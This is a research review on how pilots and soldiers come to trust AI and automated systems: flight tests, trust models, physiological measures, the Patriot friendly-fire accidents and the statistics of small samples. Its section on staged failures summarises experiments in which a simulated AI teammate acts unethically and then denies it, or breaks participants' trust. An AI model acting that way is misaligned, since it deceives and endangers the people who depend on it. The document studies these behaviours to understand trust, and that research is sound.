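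Safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the X-62A's dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but little evidence of how much the pilots trusted them, because even a deeply suspicious pilot would leave the AI on if it never did anything alarming.

### Why a pilot who trusts the machine may still take over

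The Canadian defence researcher Ming Hou and his colleagues have proposed a threshold model of trust. It separates an operator's trust in a machine from the threshold, which is the level of trust the situation requires. The operator leaves the machine in control while their trust is above the threshold, and intervenes if the threshold rises above it.

Suppose a pilot's trust in an autonomous aircraft stays at 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for an entire flight. If letting the aircraft cruise by itself requires trust of 0.4 and letting it land requires 0.8, the pilot will let it cruise but take over to land. A researcher who only counted takeovers might wrongly conclude that the pilot lost trust during the approach.

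*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* applies this model to about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat Challenger 2 light aeroplane that the Toronto company Ribbit had equipped to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers used recordings to rate how much trust they had felt at the time, and also estimated their thresholds.

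*Taxi.* The threshold was very low because the aircraft moved slowly along fixed routes and little could go wrong. The pilot still sometimes took over. The system accelerated and braked more gently than a person would, which made the pilot impatient when the test had nothing to do with taxiing. The engineers considered this gentle handling part of the design.

During take-off, the threshold rose with the aircraft's speed. The crew had to watch the engine, the centreline and the remaining runway, and wind made the take-off less predictable. Just after lift-off, any sudden dip of the nose alarmed the pilot and reduced trust, even if it was safe. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the system. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure.

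During cruise, trust grew slowly as the system kept flying well. It always held a more precise path and gave a more comfortable ride than the test pilot. The crew's experience with ordinary autopilots probably gave them some initial trust but may also have raised their expectations.

*Landing.* The threshold rose fastest and peaked in this phase, because the aircraft had to lose energy while following a precise path to the ground. After the aircraft left the runway, both trust and the threshold returned to their taxi levels.

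The most interesting exception came when the team rocked the aircraft at different speeds to learn how it responded. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, even though they knew the system had finer control. Their reluctance seems to have come from the feeling of being thrown around without a hand on the stick, so better information about the system might not have changed it.

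Under the threshold model, a hand near the switch is a poor measure of trust by itself, because a pilot's hand may hover there at take-off only because the stakes are high. Comparing the same pilot's hand position over many take-offs would be more informative, since the demands would be similar each time. If the hand moved farther from the switch over those take-offs, growing trust would be a reasonable explanation, although the pilot might also have become complacent or bored.

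However, the study illustrates the model more than it tests it. The participants worked out their past trust and thresholds partly from the takeovers and body language in the recordings. If they saw a takeover, they could infer that the threshold had exceeded their trust, so the model was almost certain to fit. To test the model properly, researchers could ask pilots for both numbers before each phase of flight and then check whether the numbers predicted who took over.

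The taxi example also suggests that the threshold includes factors other than the trust required. An impatient pilot may trust the system completely to reach the runway but want to get there sooner. Raising the threshold to account for impatience makes the model fit, but the threshold then no longer measures how much trust the situation demands.

Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which was developing the aircraft, and a sixth was Hou, who had helped create the model. An independent team might have presented different sequences, particularly ones in which the system performed badly. The authors acknowledge that the flights were not designed as trust research, and they conclude that such models cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions. The paper mainly covers normal operations and omits some confidential details of the technology.

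### Looking for trust in the body

Researchers want software that measures trust directly from bodily signals, so that a cockpit could respond when a pilot trusts it too much or too little. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and it is weaker than some headline results suggest.

The US Army has searched widely for suitable signals. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) compared soldiers' answers to three trust questionnaires after each session in a combat-vehicle simulator with about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from their simulated missions. Trust in the autonomous systems correlated with heart rate, variation in heart rate, breathing rate, pupil size, where the soldiers looked and several patterns of brain activity. It was also related to how descriptively the soldiers spoke, measured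 partly by counting adjectives.

With so many variables, some correlations will appear by chance. If none of 300 variables were related to trust, and the team tested each one once at the usual 5 percent level, about 15 would still look significant. Testing them against several questionnaires would produce more false positives. Some of the Army's correlations are probably real, but no one can know which ones until they appear again in new data. Crowell and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and plan to vary trust deliberately in later studies.

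Several of the signals are also not specific to trust in machines. Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate correlated with trust in human teammates as well. A monitor that relied on them might detect a soldier's unease but not whether the robot, the driver or the enemy caused it.

Gaze is a more specific measure because it shows what a person is looking at. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried to predict trust from gaze alone. Their 22 participants, five of whom had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, directed simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. The system recommended flight paths, switching between good and poor ones every three minutes without warning. A poor path could take a drone through a no-fly zone. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 roughly every 30 to 60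 seconds, similar to the approach in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study.

The researchers made a heat map of where each person looked on the screen in the 30 seconds before each rating. They labelled each rating "high" or "low" relative to that person's median, then trained several programs to guess the label from the map. People's gaze was more scattered when their trust was low than when it was high, which fits the idea that distrustful operators look around to check things.

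The best program was right 76 percent of the time. It also caught 100 percent of the low-trust cases, and Gibbs and colleagues conclude that identifying trust from gaze is reliable. But when it said "low trust", it was correct only 76 percent of the time. Together, these figures imply that it answered "low trust" almost every time. There were 1,037 test cases, and about 76 percent of them, or 788, must have been low-trust. A program that ignored the gaze data and always said "low trust" would score

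accuracy = 788 / 1,037 ≈ 0.76

recall = 788 / 788 = 1.00

precision = 788 / 1,037 ≈ 0.76

The best program achieved these same scores. Because the scores are rounded, it might have recognised a few cases of high trust, but it would detect overtrust too rarely to be useful as a warning. The other programs identified some high-trust cases, but their overall accuracy was 70 to 74 percent, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

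The differences in gaze may still be real, even though the programs that used them did not predict trust well. The programs also needed data from the person whose trust they were predicting, and a version trained on other people performed poorly. Richardson, Buchner and colleagues, however, argue in *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic* that models based on bodily signals can work across operators. If they are right, gaze alone may have been too little information. Either way, researchers should report how well a program does compared with always guessing the most common answer.

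### Drone wingmen and AI battle managers

Pilots have begun to work with AI in the air outside these experiments. In August 2025, American fighter pilots took directions from an AI "air battle manager" for the first time, according to Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025). They used it to confirm they were on track and to get faster reports of enemy aircraft. According to Raft, the company behind the system, pilots flew F-35s, F/A-18s and F-16s in the trial, and the AI worked from a simulated sensor feed. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to that person.

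Those requests could be a good measure of trust, because a pilot can make one without stopping to fill in a questionnaire. Researchers would also need to record what the AI had just said and whether it was right. A pilot who asked for a human only after bad advice would show good resolution. But a pilot who never asked might trust the AI, be too busy to ask, or not want to seem difficult.

Collaborative combat aircraft are flying too. *Northrop Grumman’s Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the YFQ-48A taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed by itself in its first fully autonomous flight. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A, gives the most detailed pilot's account in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). He describes the first live flight in which the shared autonomy software controlled one of these drones. The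 software had to hold an altitude and a speed, stay inside an area on a map, and decide which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

A takeover count would record this as one disengagement, but it isn't clear that Search's trust had fallen. He was supervising a first flight and wanted to prevent unexpected turns. In the threshold model, the situation required a lot of trust, and he had not yet had a chance to develop that trust in the software.

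Search's main argument also makes takeovers harder to interpret. Pilots have traditionally treated unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an agent may surprise its operator because it has found a better solution. Search recommends that the Air Force teach operators to judge surprising behaviour on its merits, using estimates of how reliable the agent is at each kind of task. Researchers would have to make the same judgement, because a log of button presses doesn't show whether the operator overrode a mistake, which is good supervision, or an improvement, which is undertrust.

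None of these accounts includes measurements of pilots' trust. The test teams may have collected some, but armed forces and manufacturers have reasons to keep such data private, especially if it shows when pilots ignore their drones.

Mark Jbeily, the Navy instructor who wants pilots to gain trust in drones by flying with them, compares this to firing real missiles at test ranges. But he told TWZ that training would also need a simulated part, partly because the drones may be dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilot. At that distance, some of the measures from the L-29 wouldn't work, because the pilot couldn't see the drone out of the window or feel it turn too hard. Researchers would have to study how often the pilot checks the drone on a display, changes its orders or asks for an explanation of its actions.

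## How trust is lost and whether it returns: accidents and staged failures

Researchers learn little from flight tests about how operators react when a machine does serious harm, because test teams work hard to prevent such harm. Instead, they read accident investigations or make a simulated teammate misbehave and observe how people respond. The accidents involve real operators in real danger, but nobody was measuring their trust in the machine. The experiments measure it, though often in people who don't do the job for a living.

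### Two friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot units

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

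The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. It also queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

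The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and mentioned trust in only one, the firing doctrine and training. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training did not focus on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Most of the other factors had little to do with the crew's attitude. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew did not know about.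 The American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how it was lost. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the lab's review of the two incidents. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile launched at the false track hit the F/A-18 instead.

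Excessive trust became a popular explanation for both incidents. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the general who requested the laboratory's review complaining of operators' "absolute trust in automation". *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) attributes the shootings to "excess trust", although it also lists other problems, including poor training and lack of time.

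This explanation has some merit for the Tornado, because the crew accepted a wrong classification after being trained to trust the system. But this shows only that they complied, and they may have done so because the rules allowed it and they thought a missile was about to hit them. How much choice they had depends on how much time they had, and the sources disagree about that. The British inquiry gives about a minute, which is long enough to at least ask someone else. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, in which a crew can do little except follow the system or ignore it. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the inquiry had access to witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, but the two figures may measure different intervals.

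Overtrust is a much weaker explanation for the F/A-18 accident. The officer either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in, and so misunderstood what an order would do. The launchers were on standby because commanders had become less willing to let the system fire.

### A helicopter crew that engaged the autopilot too late

On the night of 10 March 2015, an Army UH-60M Black Hawk crashed into the water off Florida during a training exercise, killing four Louisiana guardsmen and seven Marines. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015) reports the military investigation's findings. The crew were not supposed to fly with a cloud ceiling below 1,000 feet, and a witness said the pilot had learned less than an hour before take-off that it was under 200 feet. Over the water, the pilot lost his bearings and handed control to the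 co-pilot, who was also disoriented. The co-pilot suggested using the autopilot, but it did not work because the helicopter was by then outside the autopilot's operating limits.

Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) use this crash as one of two case studies in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*. They point out that the crew had set up the automatic hover but engaged it "far too late", and ask why the crew were reluctant to use automation.

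They give no evidence that the crew were reluctant. The crew had set up the automatic hover, which would be odd if they distrusted it. Disoriented pilots may not realise how disoriented they are, or may be too busy fighting the controls to think of the autopilot. The pilot had more than 6,000 flying hours, but only about 82 of them were with night-vision goggles in this model of helicopter, and the co-pilot had 13 such hours. Neither man survived to explain the delay, and inexperience could account for it as well as distrust does.

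The misplaced trust that the investigators found was in the pilot. Neither his crew nor the crew of a second helicopter, which turned back, challenged his decision to fly. The investigators thought this was probably because the crews had "high respect and over-confidence" in his judgement and flying. They recommended refresher training on weather briefings, disorientation and crew coordination.

### Why accident records overstate misplaced trust

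Anyone who reads an accident report knows that the machine was wrong, or that it would have helped. Hindsight bias then makes the operator's choice look worse than it did at the time. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew who shot down the Tornado would have saved their battery by doing the same thing, and nobody would have accused them of trusting the system too much. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

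However, hindsight bias does not mean that the officer was right. The Army could have shown other officers the same displays, without telling them the outcome, and counted how many aborted the launch.

Accident records also leave out the occasions when the same trust did no harm. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Those crews had the same training as the crews in the accidents and presumably trusted the system just as much, but nobody cites them as examples of overtrust.

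Suppose investigators find that operators accepted the machine's output without checking it in nine accidents out of ten. That sounds damning, but if operators also skip the check on 90 percent of safe shifts, the accidents are no evidence that skipping it is dangerous. If they skip it on only 30 percent of safe shifts, and accidents are rare, then skipping it goes with a risk about

(0.9 / 0.3) / (0.1 / 0.7) = 21

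times as high. The accident reports would look the same in both cases. Only somebody who had watched the safe shifts could tell them apart.

Patriot's error rate also depends on whether one counts engagements or sorties. Two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot units shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles so heavily that even a very rare error could account for a large share of launches. A crew might see the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and reasonably conclude that it was reliable, although its reports of incoming missiles deserved much less trust. The crews' trust would have needed very good resolution to reflect that difference, and their training did not prepare them for it.

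The label "overtrust" can also hide faults in training and design. Hawley reports that the Army's own prewar tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that operator training did not cover this. He warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what they had learned to do. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

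The same thing happens with other accidents. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, blame the two Boeing 737 Max crashes on "misplaced trust in the software at multiple levels". Yet their account is mostly about Boeing's design of the flight-control software and its wish to avoid the cost of retraining pilots. They criticise the trust of the manufacturer and the regulator, while the pilots were struggling against the software.

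The diagnosis matters because the obvious remedy for too much trust, making operators more sceptical, would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder and might make operators hesitate over real threats in a heavy missile attack. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin, 2004). Trust was probably one of the causes, but the inquiry gives no reason to consider it the main one.

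### Breaking trust on purpose

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can compare a teammate that misbehaves with one that doesn't. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, gave each of forty pairs of people a simulated autonomous teammate. In each of three missions, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it. People with an unethical teammate trusted both it and the team as a whole less, and neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. The team's score was no lower, though, and the unethical teammates had shorter times.

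Every team heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment cannot show whether silence would have been worse. An apology might limit the loss of trust without reversing it.

The focus groups in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* suggested the same thing. In another study in the paper, people read about an AI that recommended actions, some of which broke ethical principles. The kind of principle it broke affected how unethical they thought the AI was, but not how much they trusted it. All seven people who wrote *Towards Ethical AI* also worked on this paper, and the team tasks sound similar, so their agreement is weaker support than a replication by another laboratory would be.

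*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports a related experiment that seems to contradict both. A hidden person played the AI in a team with two participants, again over three missions, and trust in the AI was back to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3. But the researchers measured trust after each mission, so for teams with an unethical AI, the Mission 1 level already included the damage from the AI's first offence. Trust may have recovered from a later dip without returning to where it was before the AI did anything wrong.

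Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming*, studied how people experience a breach of trust. Participants spent an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with four autonomous agents, one of which broke their trust twice. The researchers compared five responses to these breaches, from no repair to a repair attempt by the whole team of agents. Participants rated their trust throughout and wrote about the experience at the end.

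People wrote about five themes: their emotions, changes in performance, who was to blame, loss of trust, and whether they had expected the breach. These themes, together with individual differences, helped explain how much trust people lost. Part of this explanation is nearly circular, since someone who writes about losing trust has probably also given low ratings. The remarks about expecting the breach are also open to hindsight bias, because people wrote them afterward. Asking people halfway through whether they expected any agent to let them down would have been a better test.

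The abstracts of these studies do not describe the participants as pilots, soldiers or rescue workers, and the abstract by Robbins-Roth and colleagues does not give the number of participants. Most were likely students or other volunteers, since researchers who had recruited professionals would probably have said so. After an hour with an unfamiliar agent, people also have little good experience to weigh against its bad behaviour, whereas a pilot may have flown with a system for years before it fails.

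It is also unclear how far findings about ethics apply to ordinary failures. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft because it misidentified it, not by choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compares how people's trust in human and robot partners responds to repair after each kind of violation. After an error, an explanation of what went wrong and how engineers fixed it could give people good reason to expect different behaviour next time, whereas an apology for a deliberate act gives them little reason to.

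### How trust spreads between colleagues

Most operators hear about a machine's failure from somebody else. Some test pilots, for example, repeated a false rumour about Auto-GCAS. In a 2025 experiment, researchers examined how such second-hand trust works and whether friends influence people more easily than strangers do.

Sixty-four people worked in pairs, some with a friend and some with a stranger, on a simulated threat-detection task. Over 15 sessions, each pair worked with two drones that differed in reliability. The drones made suggestions, but the participants made the final decisions. They rated their trust in drones they had worked with directly and in drones they knew only through their partner.

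Trust in the drones spread from partner to partner among both friends and strangers. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but this made no significant difference to how far trust in the drones spread. Perhaps people mainly wanted to know how often a drone had been right, which a stranger can report as well as a friend can. With only 32 pairs, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

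The participants were not described as professionals, and professionals have reasons to weigh colleagues' reports differently. Controllers work more informally with colleagues they know well, and a fighter pilot may take a warning from an experienced instructor more seriously than one from a new arrival. Expertise might therefore matter more than friendship. A follow-up could pair pilots with partners who have different levels of experience and have some partners pass on a false rumour.

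The experiment suggests that a single failure could affect many operators who never saw it. This differs from the pull-down effect, in which one person's loss of trust in a faulty machine spreads to reliable ones. The two effects could combine, so that a squadron loses trust in all its drones because one pilot had trouble with one of them.

### Whether professionals' trust returns

After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, took away their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the war, and Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. These restrictions are evidence about the institution's willingness to rely on Patriot, but they do not show what the crews thought of it. The crews could not have shown renewed trust by using the system more,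 even if they had wanted to.

The Army also changed its training. Crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to check the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. But he says training is still too short and similar mistakes still occur in tests when events depart from the script. If so, the continuing restrictions may be good calibration, because trust should return only if the system and its crews have become more trustworthy.

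The best evidence that professionals' trust can recover still comes from Auto-GCAS. F-16 pilots' trust in it rose despite early errors and a later nuisance problem. But these faults were irritating rather than fatal, and the study did not track individual pilots' trust from a particular fault to its repair.

In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) had a hidden person play an autonomous member of a simulated drone crew. Trust in this teammate fell over time, even in teams that performed well. The experiment was far shorter than the three-year Auto-GCAS study, so it cannot show whether trust would eventually have recovered.

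The Air Force pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed expected to forgive an immature machine, but wanted an explanation and signs of improvement from a mature one. The experiments on ethics tested apologies and denials, which provide neither, so they have not tested the repair these pilots asked for.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deliberately breaks professionals' trust in an AI teammate and then tracks that trust for weeks. Researchers could run one safely in a flight simulator. They could script a serious fault, then give half the pilots an apology and the other half an explanation of the fault with test results for the corrected software. They should also script a second fault later, because a response that restored trust but made pilots slower to notice the next failure would do more harm than good.

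## How far findings from a few experts hold for other operators

Much of what researchers know about professionals and AI teammates comes from small groups. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 4 pilots, and Lopez and colleagues interviewed 14. Joseph Lyons's team put 13 fighter pilots in a simulator with four drones, and Ranes and colleagues tested 17 Army aviators. Air forces want to apply the results to thousands of people, and designers of hospital software or air traffic control tools might want to use them too.

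### Small and realistic, or large and artificial

The main objection to small samples is their low power, or chance of detecting a real effect. Psychologists usually aim for 80 percent power. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) takes 0.4 standard deviations as a reasonable first guess at the smallest effect worth looking for. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power requires 52 people, even in a simple experiment where everyone experiences both conditions. With 10 people, power is 24 percent. Experiments that compare different groups can need 200 people or more.

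Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 13 people, the difference between two conditions has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations in the sample to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least half.

Lyons, by contrast, told Dolan that researchers should test theories "in realistic domains with non-student samples wherever possible", since earlier work on the pull-down effect came from laboratories and might not apply to Air Force tasks. But he also stressed that his sample of 13 pilots was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study with other people and in other settings.

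A simple calculation helps to compare the two positions. Suppose researchers want to know how far pilots' trust falls after a failure, and people's reactions have a standard deviation of 1 point. The typical error of an estimate is

√(b² + 1/n)

where *n* is the number of participants and *b* is how far the participants' group differs from pilots on average. For 13 randomly chosen pilots, *b* is zero and the typical error is 0.28 points. For 500 students who react 0.6 points more strongly than pilots, it is 0.60. The students give the better estimate only if their average reaction is within about 0.27 points of the pilots'.

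Nobody knows how far findings from a few experts hold for other operators, because researchers rarely give both groups the same task and compare their trust. Scielzo and Lin tested both pilots and novices but did not report the difference. In the 1996 study that Lee and See describe, pilots trusted automation more than students did, so researchers should not assume that experts and other operators trust it equally. Lyons seems to be right on this point, at least for pilots and when the groups differ a lot.

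Many researchers who rely on interviews think both sides are applying the wrong standard. Smith (2018), in *Generalizability in qualitative research*, accepts that a dozen interviews cannot support statistical claims about a population, but says they were never meant to. Interviewers deliberately choose a few people to understand them in detail. Smith proposes other standards, including *transferability*, which he defines as whether people in another setting could adopt something the research identified.

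Polit and Beck (2010), in *Generalization in quantitative and qualitative research*, connect transferability to what the methodologist Donald Campbell called proximal similarity. Readers rank other people, places and times by how closely they resemble those in the study, and expect the findings to hold best for the most similar ones. Readers make most of these comparisons because they know their own workplace, but the researchers have to describe the original setting well enough for them to do so.

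Campbell's version seems safer than Smith's because people can argue openly about whether two jobs are similar. Under Smith's, a finding transfers whenever readers feel that it fits their situation, so a commander who already dislikes drones will readily accept that findings from interviews with sceptical pilots transfer.

Polit and Beck also note that quantitative researchers seldom have the random samples that the usual statistical tests assume. The vast majority of studies of people in nursing and health care lack them. The same is true of trust research, where five hundred student volunteers are not a random sample of pilots, or even of students.

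### How many interviews are enough

Interviewers often stop at saturation, when they hear nothing new. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) measured when this happened in interviews with 60 women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria. The interviews asked how accurately people tell researchers about sex. The team analysed them six at a time and counted the new codes in each batch.

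The 30 interviews in Ghana produced 109 codes. The first 6 interviews contained 80 of them (73 percent) and the first 12 contained 100 (92 percent). Adding interviews with 30 women from Nigeria produced only five more codes, and only one of those was new in substance. Guest and colleagues conclude that 12 interviews should usually be enough to understand what a fairly similar group of people have in common.

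Later reviews give similar numbers. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) found that studies based on real data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. Most of these studies had narrow aims and participants who were similar to one another. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, recommend 9 interviews for finding the themes but 24 for understanding them well, which they call "meaning saturation". So 14 pilots are probably enough to reveal the main topics, but may be too few to show all that pilots mean by them.

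The 92 percent figure is less reassuring for safety research, because a designer may care most about a rare remark, such as one pilot's account of a drone that nearly hit him. After 12 interviews, Guest and colleagues had found 97 percent of the codes that turned out to be common, but only 82 percent of the rare ones. All these percentages are shares of the codes they eventually found, so they leave out any views that none of the women expressed.

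Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, suggest replacing saturation with *information power* as the guide to sample size. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. Information power depends on how narrow the study's aim is, how closely the participants' experience fits that aim, whether the study uses established theory, how good the interview conversations are, and how the researchers plan to analyse them.

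The 14 pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed do well on some of these conditions, because the topic was narrow and they were experts on military flying. But they were predicting how they would react to an AI teammate, and 14 pilots who had flown with one for a year would have held much more relevant information. Information power explains why these two groups are not equally useful, which a rule that sets a fixed number of interviews cannot do. But it gives no number, so researchers can use it to defend almost any sample.

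Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, do give numbers. If a share *p* of all pilots hold a view, and researchers choose *n* pilots at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If none of the *n* pilots hold the view, the largest share of all pilots who could plausibly hold it, with 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

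| | 4 interviews | 14 interviews | 29 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing a view that 10% of pilots hold at least once | 34% | 77% | 95% |
| Chance of hearing it at least twice | 5% | 42% | 80% |
| Share who could hold a view that nobody voiced | up to 53% | up to 19% | up to 10% |

Researchers who interview 14 pilots have a nearly one in four chance of missing a concern that one pilot in ten shares. If none of the 14 mentions a fear of hacking, almost a fifth of all pilots could still have it.

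Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that everyone who holds a view mentions it. If only half of them mention it, the chance of hearing it in 14 interviews falls from 77 to 51 percent. Guest and colleagues warn that a person's failure to mention something does not show that it is absent or unimportant.

Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that this arithmetic treats themes as already present in the data, when in their view researchers create them. They also object to judging a theme mainly by how many people mention it, and argue that larger samples can lead to shallower analysis. They concede that the tool may be of some use in research that relies on agreement between coders.

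The objection is sound for a theme that researchers interpret from many remarks, such as pilots seeing themselves as parents of a machine. It is much less convincing for a concern that a pilot either has or does not have, such as the fear that a drone will fly into them. Some pilots have that fear whether or not anyone interviews them, so it makes sense to ask how likely a study is to include one of them.

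A small group can also provide reliable information about facts that its members share. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation by the anthropologists Romney, Batchelder and Weller that as few as four highly knowledgeable people can give extremely accurate answers about their field. The calculation applies only if the questions have right answers and belong to one area of knowledge, and if people answer independently. Four pilots can therefore reliably explain why an aircraft might need to enter a forbidden area. But the question of how far they trust an AI has no single right answer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of what other pilots would say.

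### What an experiment with 13 pilots can detect

When the same *n* people experience two conditions, the smallest effect that an experiment has 80 percent power to detect is approximately

(t₁ + t₂) / √n

where *t*₁ is the threshold for significance and *t*₂ is the extra margin needed to pass it 80 percent of the time. For 13 people, this is (2.18 + 0.87) / √13 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations. For two separate groups of 14, such as pilots and novices, it is (2.06 + 0.86) × √(2/14) ≈ 1.10.

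These are large effects. If people's reactions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means about 80 percent of pilots change in the same direction. A gap of 1.1 between pilots and novices means the average pilot scores higher than about 86 percent of novices. An effect of 0.4 could easily matter in a squadron, but an experiment with 13 people would miss it about three times out of four.

Testing each expert many times helps researchers judge whether a finding holds for other operators. Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that studying a few people thoroughly is often better than studying many people briefly. Each participant then serves as a replication of the experiment. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, and that vision scientists often publish reliable results from two or three observers.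 They also argue that averages over large groups can hide important differences between people.

Suppose that 13 pilots rate their trust on a seven-point scale with and without a faulty drone in the group. A single rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the true effect differs between pilots with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the pilots' measured effects is then

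√(0.5² + 2 × 1.5² / k)

where *k* is the number of ratings each pilot gives in each condition.

| Ratings per condition | Smallest average effect with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 |

A study in which 13 pilots each give 20 ratings per condition can detect a smaller effect (0.6 points) than one in which 52 pilots give one rating each (about 0.9 points). Each of the 13 participants in Lyons's experiment encountered 24 drones, so the small sample alone is not a reason to dismiss it. But with only 13 pilots, more ratings cannot reduce the detectable effect below 0.4 points, because the pilots differ from one another.

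Trust is also less suited to this design than vision is. Smith and Little attribute the success of vision science partly to precise measurements and small differences between observers, whereas trust ratings are imprecise and people differ a great deal. Trust also changes with experience. Researchers can have a pilot judge the brightness of a light a thousand times, but they can't repeat the surprise of a system's first failure. Twenty failures in an afternoon would mostly measure how pilots react to a machine they already know to be unreliable.

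With enough trials, researchers can also test each pilot separately and estimate how common an effect is. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, developed a method for this. Suppose that 10 of 13 pilots individually lose trust in the reliable drones, according to a test that gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. The best estimate of the share of pilots who would genuinely show the effect in this experiment is

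(10/13 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.76

If the researchers began with no view about how common the effect was, they could be 95 percent sure that more than about half of pilots would show it. This share is often more useful to a squadron than an average, because a commander needs to know how many pilots will react badly. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* explains that researchers can test each participant with almost any statistical test, as long as they control its rate of false positives. The 13 pilots still have to be representative of the rest.

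### When "no significant effect" means no effect

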